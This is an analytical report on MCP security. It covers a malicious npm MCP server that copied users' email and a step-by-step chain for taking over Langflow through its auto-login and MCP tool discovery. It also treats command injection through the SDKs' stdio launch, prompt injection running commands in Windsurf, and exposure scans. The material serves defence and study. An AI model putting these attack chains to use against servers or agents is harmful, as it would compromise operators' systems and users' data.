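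ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) reports that the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and released the malicious version on 17 September. The 1,643 total downloads also suggest a short life, since they are about eight days' worth at Koi's weekly rate. Koi also warns that a tool can be legitimate "for months" before it turns malicious, which is possible but doesn't fit this case.

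After Koi contacted the developer, the package disappeared from npm, but installed copies kept working. On 26 September, OSV, a public database of software flaws and malicious packages, published a warning that named the version (OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025)).

Customers' mail would have leaked in the same way if the shop's developer had written the email integration by hand and imported a malicious package. Koi argues that MCP servers are more dangerous than other npm packages because an assistant uses them hundreds of times without stopping to check, but an ordinary program that sends receipts doesn't check either.

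### Langflow, an honest server with flaws

Langflow is an open-source program for building AI agents and workflows, and it can offer those workflows to other hosts as MCP tools. IBM, which handles Langflow's security reports, disclosed four flaws in it on 28 October 2026. Two scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity, and attackers could exploit them without an account. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) reports that they affect every release from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8.

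Trent (2026), in *MCP as the New Attack Surface*, explains how an attacker could combine the two:

1. The attacker sends a request to Langflow's automatic login, a convenience for developers that was on by default. Langflow returns the credentials of a superuser, who can do anything in the program.
2. The attacker uses these credentials to ask Langflow's MCP endpoint for its tools, which include tools for creating and running workflows.
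3. The attacker creates a workflow that contains Python code, and Langflow runs the code on its server.

The authentication failure is a flaw in Langflow, and MCP doesn't require a server to run code that its callers write. MCP contributes to the attack in the second step, where discovery gives an attacker the same machine-readable list of operations that it gives a model.

Metasploit, a public collection of tools for testing attacks, already includes a module that connects to Langflow without credentials and lists its tools, but doesn't run code on the server. The module's author tested it with automatic login turned on, and The Hacker News notes that IBM doesn't say whether turning off automatic login is enough protection. As of 30 October, neither critical flaw was in the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited.

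That catalogue included six other Langflow flaws. Arghire (2026) reported attacks through another in *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability*. This flaw lets anyone run Python code on the server. In July, IBM's *Langflow is affected by security vulnerabilities in Model Context Protocol features* had listed seven flaws in the MCP features alone. One let a logged-in user read other users' documents and the server's signing secret by putting a disguised file path in an MCP resource request.

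Langflow's developers had already tried to repair automatic login, but according to Trent, they shortened the life of the credentials it gave out and still let anonymous callers obtain them. Version 1.13.0, released on 22 October, turns the feature off by default. That release is the only fix for the four October flaws, and IBM offers no workaround for anyone who can't upgrade.

### How the official SDKs start local servers

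MCP hosts communicate with local servers through a transport called stdio. The host first has to start the server, using a command in its configuration file. An entry for the parcel-tracking server might look like this:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "parcel-tracker": {
      "command": "npx",
      "args": ["-y", "parcel-tracker-mcp"]
    }
  }
}
```

The SDK runs this command with roughly the same rights as the host. The SDK can't check beforehand that the program is an MCP server, because the program can't answer messages until it is running. A stranger who can edit the entry can therefore run any command on that machine.

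That is harmless if only the computer's owner can edit the file, since the owner could type the same command into a shell. But some products let users add MCP servers through a web page and pass the users' input to the SDK. In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* described the result as a systemic vulnerability in all the official SDKs. The company ran commands on six live platforms and listed flaws in ten products. In several, including Agent Zero and Langchain-Chatchat, an attacker didn't need an account. In the code editor Windsurf, prompt injection could run a command without any action by the user. At the time of the report, three of the ten products had patches.

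OX Security asked Anthropic to change the SDKs, for instance by allowing only commands on an approved list. Anthropic declined and called the behaviour "expected". According to OX, Anthropic also said that the design was a secure default and that developers were responsible for checking their inputs. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* notes that "expected" is the only word on the record from Anthropic itself.

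The Model Context Protocol maintainers take the same general position in their documentation. They write that a malicious local server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run", so the SDK doesn't try to protect the client from it. Their *Security Policy* refers to a longer list of intentional behaviours that don't count as vulnerabilities.

The maintainers assume that whoever chooses the command has the right to run programs on the machine. That assumption was false in the products OX cites. The products' developers are therefore responsible for the flaws, but the design is also poor, because so many of them misuse it. The SDKs could at least make developers confirm explicitly that a command comes from a trusted source.

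OX's proposed list of approved commands would protect less than it appears to. The list would have to include `npx` because so many servers start with it, yet `npx` can download and run any package on npm. OX's own table includes Upsonic, a product whose approved list an attacker could bypass through the arguments to `npx`. Two of IBM's July flaws in Langflow were also incomplete filters, one for configuration parameters and the other for arguments to the container program Docker. According to VentureBeat, the strongest technical argument on Anthropic's side is that filtering would either break the transport or move the attack one layer down.

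A safer rule for a web product, also recommended by OX Security, is to let users choose only from complete commands that the operator has configured in advance. Users could then select the parcel-tracking server but couldn't change its arguments.

### What the exposure counts measure

Headlines about MCP security often give the number of servers "at risk". "At risk" can mean servers reachable over the internet, servers that answer without authentication, or servers that an attacker has been able to misuse.

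The best-documented scan is Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet*. The company, which maps devices on the internet, sent MCP's opening messages to public addresses and recorded which tools, resources and prompts each server offered. By 28 April 2026 it had found 12,520 services, at 8,758 addresses, that answered without authentication. The count excludes servers that require a login before they list anything, because the scanner could not read their lists.

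Censys ran none of the tools, so the scan did not establish that any server was exploitable. A server may list its tools to everyone but require a token before it runs one. Some servers are meant to be public, such as weather services, and at least one appears to be a decoy full of invented keys. Still, about 90 servers listed a tool with a name such as `run_command` or `shell_exec`, and 1,056 seemed to offer direct access to a database. Nine seemed to process payments. One had tools for creating and listing payments through the company Mollie, which would be alarming if anyone who connected could use them.

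The table compares this scan with other counts. The Bitsight figure comes from SiliconANGLE's *Model Context Protocol security risks grow as unsecured servers appear* (2025). The number of servers without authentication for Zhou and colleagues is calculated from the percentages in their study of remote servers.

| Count | Servers reached | Without authentication | Tested for flaws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
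| Bitsight, December 2025 | Not given | About 1,000 with no authorisation | Not given |
| Censys, 28 April 2026 | 12,520 | 12,520 | None |
| OX Security, April 2026 | Over 7,000 | Not given | Ran commands on six live platforms |
| Zhou and colleagues, 2026 | 7,973 | About 3,200 | 119 servers with OAuth, all with at least one login flaw |

The companies behind the first two rows used different methods, so their counts don't show a twelvefold increase in five months. Censys's total passed 21,000 by 6 May, eight days after the first count. Censys had begun scanning on 24 April, so much of that growth probably came from the scanner reaching more of the internet.

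OX Security's larger estimate, "up to 200,000" vulnerable instances, deserves even less weight. Using an SDK that can start a local command doesn't make a server vulnerable unless an untrusted person can supply the command. OX also ran commands on six platforms, which is much better evidence, though it doesn't show what share of the rest is vulnerable.

The ToFu study confirmed bugs in 43% of the servers it examined, and Trend Micro's *Update on Exposed MCP Servers* describes critical flaws in two unofficial servers for Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud platforms. Multiplying ToFu's rate by Censys's total would not give the number of exploitable servers, because the samples contain different software and many of the bugs matter only in certain settings.

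### Does a shared standard make everyone vulnerable at once?

If thousands of companies use one SDK or one registry, an attacker who finds a single weakness can reach them all, just as one disease can ruin all the farmers who plant the same crop.

Suppose 1,000 shops each write their own payment integration, and each integration has a 5% chance of a serious flaw. About 50 shops will have one, and the flaws will mostly differ. If all the shops instead use one SDK with the same 5% chance of a flaw, there is a 95% chance that no shop is affected and a 5% chance that all 1,000 are. The average is still 50, but a flaw in the SDK affects 20 times that many shops. An attacker also has less work to do, because one method works on every shop.

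But sharing can lower the 5% chance of a flaw, because a thousand shops can together pay for an audit that none of them could afford alone. If the audit reduces the chance to 1%, the average number of affected shops falls from 50 to 10. The worst case is still that all 1,000 are affected, so whether sharing is worthwhile depends on how much worse one widespread failure is than many small ones, and on how quickly a fix reaches everyone.

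The ten products OX Security identified support part of the monoculture argument, because their developers made the same mistake with one standard feature. Registries can also spread problems. OX submitted a harmless test server to 11 MCP registries, and nine accepted it. Verifying publishers' names, as the official registry does, wouldn't keep malicious code out.

When developers use the same software, one fix or warning can serve all of them. A flaw in MCP Inspector, a program developers use to test their servers, let attackers run code on the developers' machines. The maintainers fixed it for everyone in version 0.14.1. Similarly, one OSV entry warned every user of `postmark-mcp` and gave an exact version number that a scanner could look for.

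A fix to the SDKs would take time to spread, because each product's developers have to adopt the new SDK and each operator then has to update the product. OX Security is therefore too optimistic when it writes that such a change would "instantly" protect every project downstream. Old versions stay in use for a long time. In late August 2026, CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) counted 275 internet addresses sending requests that matched a flaw Langflow had fixed in version 1.7.1, when the current release was 1.11.5. The flaw was in the download of profile pictures and was unrelated to MCP. These were attempts, not confirmed break-ins, but attackers evidently thought unpatched servers were worth looking for.

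MCP's numbers look bad partly because a shared protocol makes its servers easy to count. Integrations that companies write for themselves have no comparable record. Public flaw databases mostly cover software that other people can install, so a mistake in the shop's twenty lines of database code would probably never get an entry. A scanner such as Censys's also can't recognise a private interface by sending it a standard message.

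The same visibility helps attackers, who can send one `tools/list` request to every address they find and read what each server offers. With a private interface, they would first have to work out the format. That obscurity protects the shop somewhat from attacks aimed at everyone, but very little from someone targeting it. The available evidence can't show which kind of integration leads to more successful attacks overall.

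### What the NSA recommends

The US National Security Agency (NSA) published guidance on MCP on 20 May 2026. Its concerns include missing authentication, changes to approved servers and poor logs, and it makes nine recommendations. The NSA reports no tests of these recommendations, so the table compares each one with the cases above and the experiments in earlier sections.

| Recommendation | What the evidence suggests |
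| --- | --- |
| Choose supported projects, and run them locally when possible | Anyone who checked the publisher could have found the real Postmark server. Langflow had active maintainers and still had critical flaws |
| Separate components by how far they are trusted, and filter outgoing traffic | This could limit what an attacker reaches from a hijacked Langflow server. A filter that approves Postmark as a destination would still let the blind copies out |
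| Validate parameters | ToFu's results show that many servers need better checks, but incomplete filters failed in Langflow |
| Run tools in a sandbox with few rights | A sandbox limits the damage from OX's attacks. It can't stop an email server from misusing email |
| Sign messages and make them expire | Signatures detect tampering on the way. A malicious server can sign its own messages |
| Filter tool outputs | Filters blocked all four attacks in one small study, while a simple scanner of descriptions missed 25 of 45 |
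| Log calls and results | A log of the agent's calls would show the right recipient. The mail service's log would show the blind copy |
| Track and patch flaws | A new version is the only remedy IBM offers for Langflow's October flaws |
| Scan the network for open servers | Censys found thousands with ordinary MCP requests |

Patching and scanning have the most direct support. A company can send an unauthenticated `tools/list` request to each of its own addresses, and Trent advises investigating every successful reply as a problem. Requiring authentication would close most of those gaps, though the NSA doesn't recommend it separately.

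The NSA's guidance on expiring messages draws on the session rules of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security standards. The NSA advises tying each request to a time and a context so that nobody can replay it. That would stop an attacker from resending a captured refund request, but it would not prevent the duplicate refunds that a legitimate client's retries can cause.

The NSA advises running servers locally because this keeps private data off a stranger's machine. But a local server also runs its author's code on the user's machine, often with the user's own permissions. A remote parcel-tracking server receives only what the agent sends it, while a local one might be able to read every file in the support worker's account. The case for running a stranger's server locally is therefore weak without a sandbox.

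Patching also conflicts with another common precaution. Trent recommends pinning every server to an exact version, so that new releases aren't installed automatically. This would have protected anyone who had pinned version 1.0.15 of `postmark-mcp`. But the package was two days old when it turned malicious, and anyone who first installed it later that week would have pinned the malicious version. Waiting two weeks before installing any new release would have avoided it, because OSV published its warning after nine days. The same wait would have left a Langflow server vulnerable for eight days after IBM announced the October flaws, so a company needs a way to install urgent security fixes sooner.
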